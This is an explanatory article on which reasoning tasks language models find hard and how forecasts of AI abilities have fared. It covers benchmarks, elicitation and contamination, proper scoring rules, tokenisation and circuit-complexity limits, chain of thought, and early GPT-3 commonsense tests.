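# Which Reasoning Tasks Language Models Find Hard, and How Forecasts of Their Abilities Have Fared

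## Reasoning tasks, difficulty and the scoring of forecasts

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text. It contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which its developers set by training the program to predict the next word in a vast collection of writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. In 2020 researchers disagreed about whether the mistakes of an early model, GPT-3, showed that it could not reason. Since then, people who study AI safety have published forecasts, and sometimes bet money, on what the next models would fail to do. These disputes raise the questions of whether anyone can know beforehand which reasoning tasks will be harder for models, and how accurate the forecasts turned out to be.

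A reasoning task is one whose answer takes several dependent steps and does not come from memory. One example is working out how many keystrokes it takes to type the numbers from 1 to 500. Few people know the total from memory, but they can find it by counting 9 one-digit numbers, 90 two-digit numbers and 401 three-digit numbers, then adding 9 + 180 + 1,203 keystrokes to get 1,392.

### How a model produces text

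Language models process text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. One run of the network, called a forward pass, takes in the tokens so far and gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Because the network has a fixed number of layers (96 in GPT-3), each pass does about the same amount of computation whether the next token finishes a nursery rhyme or answers an arithmetic problem. A model that must answer immediately therefore has only one or two passes to work out the answer.

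*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. Earlier models needed further training on thousands of examples for each new task. With GPT-3, a user typed an instruction and perhaps a few dozen solved examples, and the model continued the pattern without any change to its weights. It answered 71.2% of the questions in one trivia test this way, but Brown and colleagues noticed that it had trouble with questions like "If I put cheese into the fridge, will it melt?"

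Two years later, a different style of prompt raised scores without any new training. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) asked a model how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the prompt included a solved example that gave only the answer, the model produced the wrong answer, 27. When the example showed its working, the model wrote out 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. These intermediate steps are called a chain of thought. On GSM8K, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) made up of mathematical word problems, the method more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models. It improved scores little or not at all on problems that take a single step.

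The steps help because each token becomes input to the next pass, so the model can write down an intermediate result and use it later. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) notes the theoretical point that a chain of thought lets a network of limited depth solve problems it otherwise could not. But extra passes alone do not seem to be enough. When Wei and colleagues had a model print a row of dots as long as the equation it needed, the model did about as well as with no chain of thought. Writing the reasoning after the answer did not help either.

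GPT-3 had learned only to continue text. A reasoning model goes through a further stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the outputs they want, and it comes out writing a long chain of thought before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe: DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, had the model make 16 attempts at each question and let a program check the final answers. Each attempt earned a reward r, and training made that attempt more or less likely in future according to its "advantage":

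A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

A rare correct attempt is therefore strongly reinforced. If all 16 attempts earn the same reward, the advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so training can help much more with a task the model occasionally solves than with one it almost never solves. This first experiment used no worked solutions, yet accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% while the chains of thought grew longer. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) points out that the reward arrives only after thousands of tokens, so it gives little indication of which step went wrong.

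### What "harder" can mean

The claim that a task is hard for language models can mean that a particular model scores lower on it than on other tasks, or that models mastered it later than other tasks. It can also be a comparison with people, since models fail at some things people find easy and manage some things people find hard. A task is often hard in one of these senses but not in another, so evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

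A low score on a task does not necessarily mean that later models will take long to master it. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that the reasoning model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, but had scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games whose rules the player must discover. A forecast based on that model alone would have predicted that models would master the games long after mathematics. By September, a later model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 99.9% on the games and 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a very hard mathematics benchmark, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement.

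Models also master some tasks late because developers had no cheap way to train for them, rather than because of anything about the tasks themselves. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. The laboratories had deliberately worked on those fields, and a program can check the answers there, as DeepSeek's kind of training requires.

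Tasks that are easier for people can be harder for models, as ARC-AGI-3 already shows. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, members of the public with no special puzzle experience can solve all of its games, though hardly any of them could have proved the conjecture. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same reversal on a smaller scale in word puzzles, where people found words such as "data" and "papa" more than 80% of the time and models missed them more than 92% of the time. The models also agreed with one another about which puzzles were hard (a mean correlation of 0.457) more than any of them agreed with people, though the two comparisons used different units.

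Human difficulty partly predicts which items models find hard. *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, sorted items by how many of three human judgments were right. One mid-sized model, Aya Expanse 32B, solved 17.8% of the items with no correct human judgments and 46.8% of those with three. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items with no correct human judgments, and the researchers found no single cause when they reviewed these items by hand. French trivia questions, which test recall and not reasoning, show a different mismatch. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), people did gradually worse from beginner to expert questions on the topics that models found hardest. The models stayed near chance at every level, probably because the training data contained little about those topics.

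These problems would not matter to a forecaster who could identify the hard items in advance by some other feature, but that has proved difficult too. *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English-Swedish Medical Question Answering* (2026) examined 894 medical questions that an existing benchmark marks as hard because models fail them. The hard questions had a median length of 61 words, against 27 for the others, but this difference came from the mix of datasets. Hard questions looked like other questions from the same dataset.

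The time a task takes people is a better predictor of whether a model will succeed, up to a point. The evaluation group METR rates tasks by how long a skilled person needs, and a model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-5, released in 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and varied on the rest. Its result was therefore the same on every attempt for most of these tasks, but the length of a task didn't indicate whether that result would be success or failure.

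### Elicitation and contamination

A score depends on both the model and how testers run it. Elicitation means choosing the prompt, tools, number of attempts and computing time to get a model's best performance. The scaffold, or harness, is the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated turns.

OpenAI's puzzle-game result shows how much this can matter. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deleting moves, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

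A company has an obvious interest in reporting the setting in which its model scores best, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later found the same effect. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% in one that uses the developer's own memory features. At low reasoning effort the gap was wider, 17.5% against 98.0%. ARC Prize now publishes both figures. It defends the standard harness because it treats all models alike and because a truly general system ought to cope with those conditions. OpenAI replies that people use the models with the memory switched on. Both are reasonable things to measure, so forecasters need to specify which one they are predicting. Because scores can depend so heavily on the setup, a failure in one setup is poor evidence that a model lacks an ability.

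A model's success on a test is harder to trust if the questions or answers were in its training data, because it may be recalling what it appears to work out. This problem is called contamination. Brown and colleagues found 132 items of the Winograd test, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, in GPT-3's training data. Without those items, the score fell by only 2.6%, and they marked the result with an asterisk. Contamination can also be subtler than exact copying. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) warns that even carefully built fixed test sets become vulnerable as developers gather training data aimed at them. One defence is to keep test tasks secret. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports top scores only on task sets that the organisers withhold wholly or in part.

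### What makes a forecast testable

No result since 2020 has refuted the claim that "language models will never really reason", and no conceivable result could, because the claim names no task and its defenders can use the word "really" to reclassify any success as something other than reasoning.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, someone could have forecast an 80% chance that before October no public model would score 90% or more on the benchmark's semi-private games, in the standard harness, according to ARC Prize. This hypothetical forecast specifies a task, a threshold, the elicitation allowed, a date, a probability and a judge. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, so the forecast would have come true. If it had left out the words "in the standard harness", someone could cite the 99.9% score from outside that harness to argue that it had failed, and the wording would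 not settle the dispute. Forecasters call such rules, fixed in advance, resolution criteria. A bet on whether an AI will win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad needs them just as much.

In May 2026, METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, and it listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among recent models it had not measured. A forecast that depended on a measurement above 16 hours, or on a result for one of those models, could have been impossible to score.

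A forecast is also harder to score when it leaves out the probability. Before ARC-AGI-3 came out, ARC Prize thought that AI systems would still need more moves than people, even in games they could finish. It had recorded how many moves people took, so the idea could be tested, and GPT-6 Astra proved it wrong by using fewer moves than the human median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize reported the miss itself, but it gave no figure for how confident it had been, so nobody can judge how serious the mistake was.

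Making forecasting questions precise can also make them narrow. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI forecasting at the funder Open Philanthropy, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, debated how to handle this in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, published in the magazine Asterisk in April 2025. Narayanan complained that forecasters end up with very narrow questions because they prefer yes-or-no questions that anyone can adjudicate. He argued that AI progress has a speed limit because systems must learn from their failures inside real organisations, a thesis that no single question captures. He proposed testing whole worldviews instead, by collecting the indicators on which they differ, gathering the data, and letting people judge which view fits better.

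Cotra asked Narayanan which observations would separate his view from hers. She thought skills learned in games and simulations might transfer to messy real work, and he agreed that such transfer would count against his view. An agent that could reliably do something like shopping or wedding planning would also count against it, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. A general assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026, and was good enough that people wanted to use it, would be "a big shift".

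Narayanan told someone who disagreed with him, in advance, what would change his mind. But neither of them attached probabilities, and people could still disagree years later about what counts as "reliably". To test a worldview properly, its holder has to turn several of its consequences into dated forecasts. These would again be narrow questions, but now asked in order to test the worldview.

### Scoring a probability

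The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2. A perfect log score is 0, and worse scores are more negative.

Suppose one forecaster says there is a 90% chance that the next model will fail a task, and another says 60%. The model succeeds, so "fails" counts as 0 and their Brier scores are 0.9² = 0.81 and 0.6² = 0.36. They gave success probabilities of 10% and 40%, so their log scores are log₂ 0.1 ≈ −3.3 and log₂ 0.4 ≈ −1.3.

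| Stated chance of failure | Brier, model succeeds | Log score, model succeeds | Brier, model fails | Log score, model fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 | −3.3 bits | 0.01 | −0.2 bits |
| 60% | 0.36 | −1.3 bits | 0.16 | −0.7 bits |
| 50% | 0.25 | −1.0 bits | 0.25 | −1.0 bits |

Both forecasters did worse than a forecast of 50% would have, and the confident one did much worse. The difference of two bits means that the second forecaster gave four times as much probability to what happened. The first was not necessarily unreasonable. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster is wrong on one in ten of their 90% forecasts, so calibration can be judged only over many forecasts.

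Why square the error? *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) lists the plain absolute difference as another possible penalty, and it has a nasty property. A forecaster who believes 70% and says 70% expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. By saying 100% instead, the same person expects only 0.30. The rule pays people to exaggerate. With the Brier score, someone who believes p and says q expects

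p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest when q = p. Honesty costs 0.21 in the example and bluster 0.30. A rule under which the honest answer does best is called proper. The log score is proper as well, and the Alignment Forum's *Scoring Rules* notes that the forecasting site Metaculus builds all its scores on it.

The Brier and log scores treat extreme confidence differently. If a forecaster gives 1% to an event that then happens, the Brier score is 0.98. At 0.1% it is 0.998, which is hardly different. The log score drops from −6.6 to −10 bits between the same two forecasts, and a forecast of 0% scores negative infinity.

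### Why a tally of hits can mislead

If a forecaster gives an 80% chance that the next model will fail each of ten tasks, and the model passes them all, the forecaster would look very unreliable if the outcomes were independent. The chance of ten misses would then be 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. But all ten forecasts might rest on the same guess, that the next model would be a modest improvement. If that guess had an 80% chance of being right, the chance of missing all ten was 20%, and the ten misses carry no more information than one.

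Real cases fall in between. If every pair of outcomes has correlation ρ, then n forecasts provide about as much information as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ten forecasts and a correlation of 0.5, that is fewer than two. Model releases produce such correlations. The announcement of GPT-6 Astra, for example, reported near-perfect or perfect scores in research mathematics, puzzle games and the benchmark ExploitBench. A sceptic who had bet against all three would have been wrong three times, possibly because of a single misjudgment. Ten forecasters who read the same blogs and make the same bet about one model also provide little independent evidence. Forecasts spread over several generations of models provide more.

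The public also sees only a selection of forecasts. Suppose 200 people with no skill each make a prediction, and half are right. If 60 of the 100 who were right mention their prediction again, but only 20 of the 100 who were wrong do, the visible record shows 75% success. Opponents can bias the record the other way by citing only the failures.

A bet with a fixed date gives some protection against selective reporting of successful forecasts. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports winning a 2010 bet with Ryan Avent about autonomous vehicles. Lee had good reason to mention a win, but the bet had an end date and Avent joined in a public postmortem, while most informal predictions don't get that much scrutiny.

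Tasks are selected before anyone makes forecasts about them. People who list what the next model will fail at usually start from what the current one fails at. Benchmark builders do the same on purpose. *ARC Prize 2025* calls it an important feature of its tasks that they stay hard for AI and easy for people. Such lists leave out tasks that models could already do and tasks so far beyond them that nobody thought to ask. The remaining tasks are close to the limit of current ability, so a few months of progress can make most of a list outdated at once.

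## Predictions from how language models are built and trained

Someone who has never run a language model can predict some of its failures from how it is built and trained. Such predictions repeatedly draw on four facts: text reaches the model in chunks, each forward pass has a fixed number of layers, the model keeps nothing between turns except text, and developers can most easily reward answers that a program can check.

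How far each argument applies to a model depends on the test setup. Testers can make the model answer immediately, let it write a chain of thought first, or give it tools such as a calculator. A limit on what a model can do when it answers immediately may not apply when it can write a chain of thought. In many failed predictions, forecasters applied a limit from one setup to another.

### Numbers and words in chunks

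Before a model receives any text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens. The tokeniser's vocabulary consists largely of common strings, so that fewer tokens are needed to cover a text. The network receives each token as a unit, without a list of its letters. If "strawberry" arrives as two or three tokens, the network can count the r's only if it has learned from other text how those tokens are spelled. Digit arithmetic, spelling and writing words backwards should therefore be harder for models than a person would expect.

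GPT-3 used the same tokeniser as GPT-2, which had single tokens for only some numbers. In the forum thread *What will GPT-4 be incapable of?*, a commenter counted 819 tokens for the numbers up to 1,000 and only 93 more for those up to 200,000, so most long numbers were split into several tokens. The commenter suspected that a model might need exactly ten number tokens, one per digit, to learn operations like carrying.

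Some later tokenisers cut numbers more regularly, into groups of three digits, but started from the left. That causes trouble in a sum such as 8,765,432 + 5,678,901 = 14,444,333:

| Grouping | First number | Second number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the right | 8 · 765 · 432 | 5 · 678 · 901 | 14 · 444 · 333 |
| From the left | 876 · 543 · 2 | 567 · 890 · 1 | 144 · 443 · 33 |

When the digits in 8,765,432 + 5,678,901 are grouped in threes from the right, the chunks line up. 432 + 901 = 1,333, so the last chunk of the sum is 333 and 1 carries over. Then 765 + 678 + 1 = 1,444, which gives 444 and another 1 to carry, and 8 + 5 + 1 = 14. When the digits are grouped from the left, the chunks of the sum cover different decimal places from the chunks of the numbers being added, because the sum has one more digit. The sum's last chunk is 33. Its second digit comes from 2 + 1, and its first comes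 from adding the last digits of the middle chunks, 543 and 890. With either grouping, the model also writes the answer from left to right, although the carries move from right to left.

*Tokenization counts* (2024) tested this by adding a comma after every third digit from the right, which forces the tokeniser to group the digits so that they line up. With eight solved examples in the prompt, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8%, eliminating about nine in ten errors. The argument had correctly identified a cause of failure, but it was a weak forecast of what models would be unable to do, since adding commas removed most of the problem.

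The commenter who counted the tokens added that it was difficult to extrapolate from GPT-3's arithmetic without knowing whether OpenAI would adapt the next tokeniser to digits. Tokenisation is mainly a handicap for a model working without a chain of thought or tools. A model that writes a chain of thought can first spell a word out, one letter per token, and then reverse it, though it still has to know the spelling. A model with tools can reverse the word with a line of code and do arithmetic with a calculator.

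### A fixed number of layers

GPT-3 and its successors are transformers, which are networks built from layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention gives each position in the text a weighted average of information from the positions before it, and a small network then processes each position separately. Each layer handles all positions at the same time, which makes transformers fast to train but limits how many steps that depend on one another can be carried out in one pass.

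Theorists make this precise with circuits, which are loop-free networks of logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve when the depth stays constant as the input length n grows and the number of gates grows no faster than some power of n. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. All of them can take any number of inputs except NOT, which takes one.

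Without a chain of thought, transformers can solve only problems in TC⁰, if they store numbers with about log n bits of precision for an input of length n. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) outlines the proof, which replaces each operation in a layer with a small circuit and joins the circuits together. The circuits need MAJORITY gates to average n numbers. Since the number of layers doesn't grow with n, the total depth doesn't either.

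So the bare network must fail on any problem outside TC⁰ once the inputs are long enough. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives the example of deciding whether two points in a graph (a set of points joined by lines) are connected. Under standard assumptions, a transformer can't do this directly for graphs of every size.

### Parity and shuffled cups

A network doesn't have to go through bits one at a time to compute parity, which is whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The task looks hard because flipping any single bit changes the answer, but the order of the bits makes no difference. Attention can therefore average all the bits at once to get the share of 1s, and later processing can turn that share into odd or even.

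Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, proved that a transformer needs at least two layers to compute parity. Their proof uses the number of single-bit flips that would change a function's answer, averaged over all inputs. This average is n for parity on n bits. For any function that a one-layer transformer can compute, it is at most about √n times a power of log n, which is less than n for long strings. Earlier two-layer designs for parity relied on features that practical models lack, such as position labels that depend on the total length of the input. The three also built a four-layer design that avoids those features, so GPT-3, with 96 layers, had more than enough layers to compute parity.

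Having enough layers doesn't mean that training will find the right weights. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) showed that transformers computing such sensitive functions must be at very steep minima, where a slight change to the weights ruins the solution. The solutions are also rare. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) drew 10 million transformers with random weights, and none computed parity, even on five-bit strings. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) later proved that a random transformer almost surely fails at parity on all sufficiently long strings. These two results show that solutions take up very little of the space of possible weights, but not that training can't reach them, since training doesn't pick weights at random.

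Written steps make it easy to compute parity, which is whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s. For the string 10110, a model can write the running answers 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, where 1 means odd, and work out each one from the previous answer and the next bit. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) studied a harder version, in which only some of the bits count and the model has to learn which. Models can learn this efficiently with intermediate steps. Without them, the averaged training signal barely distinguishes the right set of bits from the others, because any two candidate sets give uncorrelated answers.

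Tracking shuffled cups is a different kind of problem because the order of the moves matters. Suppose five cups stand in a row, someone rearranges them n times, and the task is to say where the cup that started in place 1 ends up. Swapping the cups in places 1 and 2, then those in places 2 and 3, moves that cup to place 3, but the same swaps in reverse order leave it in place 2. Counting the swaps therefore doesn't help to find the cup.

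Some of the work can be done in parallel by combining neighbouring moves in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on. A thousand moves take 10 rounds and a million take 20. But the number of rounds grows like log n, so a long enough chain needs more rounds than a fixed number of layers can perform. Problems that circuits can solve with depth proportional to log n, using gates with a bounded number of inputs, make up the class NC¹. Composing rearrangements of five objects is among the hardest of these problems. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, as most theorists believe, no transformer of fixed size can compose these rearrangements for chains of every length without writing out intermediate steps. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes that a number of written steps proportional to n is enough.

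The experiment in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) fits the prediction. Without a chain of thought, the trained transformers mostly got about 20% right on a composition task, the same as randomly guessing a number from 1 to 5. The chain of thought for this task listed the partial compositions, the equivalent of writing down the arrangement of the cups after each move.

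The theory predicts that a model will fail once a chain is long enough, but a forecaster can't work out that length from these results. Twenty rounds of pairing cover a million moves, and GPT-3 had 96 layers, so the theory allows for a very long chain in a single pass. The parity results suggest that difficulties in training may set in at much shorter lengths.

### What written steps add

The problems a transformer can solve depend on how many tokens it may write. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the results for an input of length n. With about log n tokens, a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰. With a number of tokens proportional to n, it can solve at most the problems that an ordinary computer solves in time proportional to n². If the number of tokens may grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers solve in polynomial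 time. The last result comes from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023).

In the proof, a transformer imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Each token records one step of the machine, so the text serves as the tape. To find the symbol now under the head, the transformer adds up all past movements to get the head's position, finds the last step at which the head was there, and reads what the machine wrote at that step.

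These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also point out that so many forward passes through a large model are probably impractical. Still, the results remove the general objection that a language model's network is too shallow for long computations. The objection holds for a model that must answer immediately. One commenter in the GPT-4 thread extrapolated from GPT-3's direct answers and estimated that a model would need about 400 trillion weights to multiply five-digit numbers accurately, although doing it on paper takes 25 one-digit products and some addition.

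A few tasks stay hard even with written steps. Another commenter's list of tasks that GPT-4 would fail at on some inputs included factoring numbers and solving NP-complete problems (whose solutions are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, can be very slow to find). That was a safe prediction, but it would be just as safe for a supercomputer, so it doesn't distinguish language models from other computing systems.

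### The unproved assumptions

By the summer of 2026, nobody had proved that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, or even smaller than P. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (June 2026) describes the question of whether some explicit problem needs more than polynomially many gates in TC⁰ as a central open problem. In August, Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed the equality of TC⁰ and P as open. If the two classes were equal, the limit on the bare network would not rule out any polynomial-time problem, at least for networks whose internal vectors can grow with the input.

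On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the conjecture P ≠ NP. Both came with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson described them in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The two companies had already refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many theorists had built on and which assumes that a standard logic puzzle takes exponential time to solve in the worst case. Aaronson's confidence in P ≠ NP fell from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then rose to 96% with the new proofs. A day later, he wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

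None of these results decides whether TC⁰ equals NC¹, and a proof of P ≠ NP wouldn't either. But a forecast that relies on such a conjecture now looks riskier than it did a year ago, because a widely used assumption of the same sort has turned out to be false.

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) credits Chen and colleagues with the first unconditional lower bounds (ones that rest on no unproven conjecture) for multi-layer transformers that generate text. The limit depends on the product of the number of attention heads, the size of the vectors and the numerical precision, which measures how much information a layer can bring to one position. The bounds apply to networks in which each token can draw only on earlier ones, as in GPT. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that comparable bounds for networks in which tokens can also draw on later tokens would be a breakthrough in circuit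 theory, which may be why nobody has proved them yet.

### Secrets that nobody wrote down

In Twenty Questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. A chatbot playing the first role may say it has thought of something, and *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) examines where that object could be stored. The weights can't hold it, because they are the same for every user and don't change during a conversation. The visible transcript would reveal it. The hardware stores intermediate results to save time, but these follow entirely from the tokens and the weights, so they contain no additional secret. That leaves private reasoning, which many systems delete after each turn.

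Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) proved this as a theorem in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. Suppose a game of Hangman stands at "_ A T" and the player guesses C. The host must fill in the blank if the secret word is CAT and reject the guess if it is HAT. A model playing host with access only to the public conversation receives the same input in both cases, so it gives each possible reply with the same probability and can't be right for both words. Unless the conversation already determines the word, the model has no secret word for its replies to match.

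To test this, Baldelli and colleagues stopped each game after four turns and copied it into several branches. In one branch they asked for the secret word, and in each of the others they asked whether it was a particular word that fitted the game so far. A run counted as consistent if the model confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the rest. Four open-weight models were consistent in 2% to 12% of Hangman games, and in 82% to 98% when the software kept their private reasoning. Commercial-style memory systems, which retrieve facts from past conversation, did not improve consistency. A short private note that the model rewrote every turn worked about as well as keeping all the reasoning and used about a tenth of the text.

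In November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games against ChatGPT Voice, a commercial product, in which it had to choose a five-digit number and score their guesses for correct digits. In every game it said that it had picked a number and then contradicted itself, first between turns 4 and 7. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possibility, but when they guessed that number, it said that only two digits were in the right place. Five games on one account, all in Turkish, can't give a precise failure rate, but they show that the problem still occurred in a current product.

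The theorem still allows a model to give consistent answers. At each turn it could work out which numbers fit all its earlier answers, pick one at random and reply as if that were the secret. A host that does this never contradicts itself, although it doesn't commit to a number at the start. In the simulations of Kocakir and Ugurdag, its games took 5.92 guesses on average, the same as with an honest host, so a player couldn't tell the two apart from the results. The method is also hard to carry out, and a host that took its earlier answers into account on 95% of its turns still contradicted itself in 12% of simulated games.

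This argument also applies to models with a chain of thought when the software discards the chain, as the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness did after every move. Developers can remove this limit by changing the software. Some newer interfaces from OpenAI and Anthropic can keep earlier reasoning, though the model must still write the secret number there. Kocakir and Ugurdag describe a complete solution that uses tools. A server picks the number, ordinary code scores the guesses, and the player receives a cryptographic fingerprint of the number at the start to check against the number at the end.

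### Rewards that a program can compute

The last argument concerns how developers train models, and it predicts that tasks a program can score should improve first. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. A program can supply it by checking the final answer in mathematics, as in DeepSeek's recipe, or by running tests in programming. Nobody has a comparable program for judging a eulogy or a business plan. *RLPR* (2025) describes training with verifiable rewards as restricted to domains with robust checkers. It tries to get around this by using the probability that the model itself gives to a reference answer as the reward, though this still requires having a reference answer.

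Mathematics and programming should therefore have moved ahead of other fields once reasoning models arrived, and Epoch AI found its acceleration in just those two. Models have since gone far beyond school competition mathematics. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from OpenAI, reports that an internal model used about $2,000 worth of tokens in total to find new results on research problems from group theory to cryptography. Each result has a Lean certificate. The model wrote the certificates after it had found the arguments, so they show that the results are correct but not that Lean supplied the rewards in training. Laboratories also deliberately worked on these fields, so the prediction's success doesn't show what caused the progress.

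Defenders of a broader view reply that reasoning skills transfer. A model that learns on mathematics to try a second approach, or to check its work, may do the same on other tasks. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where and What to Reward?*, using a small open model with 4 billion weights. They trained copies of it on 5,000 prompts each and changed only the kind of prompt and the source of the reward. One copy was trained on competition mathematics, with rewards from a program that checked its answers. Another was trained on open-ended chat prompts, with rewards from a reward model, a second network trained to imitate human preferences.

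| Test | Before training | Mathematics with a checker | Chat with a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| AIME (harder mathematics) | 7.7% | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 26.5% | 64.2% | 79.4% |

The training on mathematics also improved programming, although its prompts contained almost no programming. It helped with open-ended requests too, but less than direct training on them did. Both results are expected under a moderate version of the transfer reply. The chat column is harder to reconcile with the original argument. The copy trained on chat never received a reward from a checker, yet it gained nearly as much in ordinary mathematics and fell behind mainly on the hardest problems. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may already partly track correctness.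 Their runs took about three hours each on one machine, so they may be weak evidence about training at the scale of a leading laboratory, where the easy gains have already been made.

Checkable answers are also not enough. The puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 are scored automatically, yet GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on them at a time when it could prove an open conjecture. For rewards to help, developers need suitable practice tasks, and the model must sometimes succeed at them. This argument concerns which skills training has reached so far, and a developer who finds a new way to score attempts can change the order in which training reaches them. It implies no permanent limit on the bare network or on a model with a chain of thought or tools.

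## Evidence from prompts and controlled experiments

Arguments from architecture and training don't show where a particular model starts to fail. The easiest way to find out is to type a question and read the answer. Both sides of the dispute about GPT-3 did this in the summer of 2020.

### Cranberry juice and cookies

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist there, argued in MIT Technology Review's *GPT-3, Bloviator* that GPT-3 learns correlations between words "and nothing more". In one prompt, someone with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell anything wrong and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access to the model, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the prompts for them.

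Marcus and Davis (2020), in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, listed all 157 runs and marked 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. They call these totals "essentially meaningless". They had designed the questions to be difficult, tried them out in AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped every question the game answered sensibly, without recording how many. They then ran most prompts through GPT-3 twice, at two settings of the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. The setting could change the verdict, as when a dining table was too wide for a doorway and GPT-3's answer was to saw the door in half at one setting and to take the table apart at the other. Some marking was also strict. In one answer, a diner without a spoon asked a neighbour to share one, and Marcus and Davis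 counted this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant.

That same summer, the alignment researcher Alex Turner asked on the forum LessWrong whether GPT-3 can reason, and posted long conversations in which it seemed to. One person replied by testing GPT-3 on questions that the older model GPT-2 had got wrong when Marcus asked them, with GPT-3 playing the physicist Stephen Hawking. GPT-3 answered that an anvil crushes a foot and that drinking hydrochloric acid by the bottle is fatal, but also that three plates with one cookie each hold eight cookies. It then wrote the questioner's next line, a polite correction of the mistake. The tester concluded that GPT-3 had handled all the questions well and had more knowledge than its answers showed.

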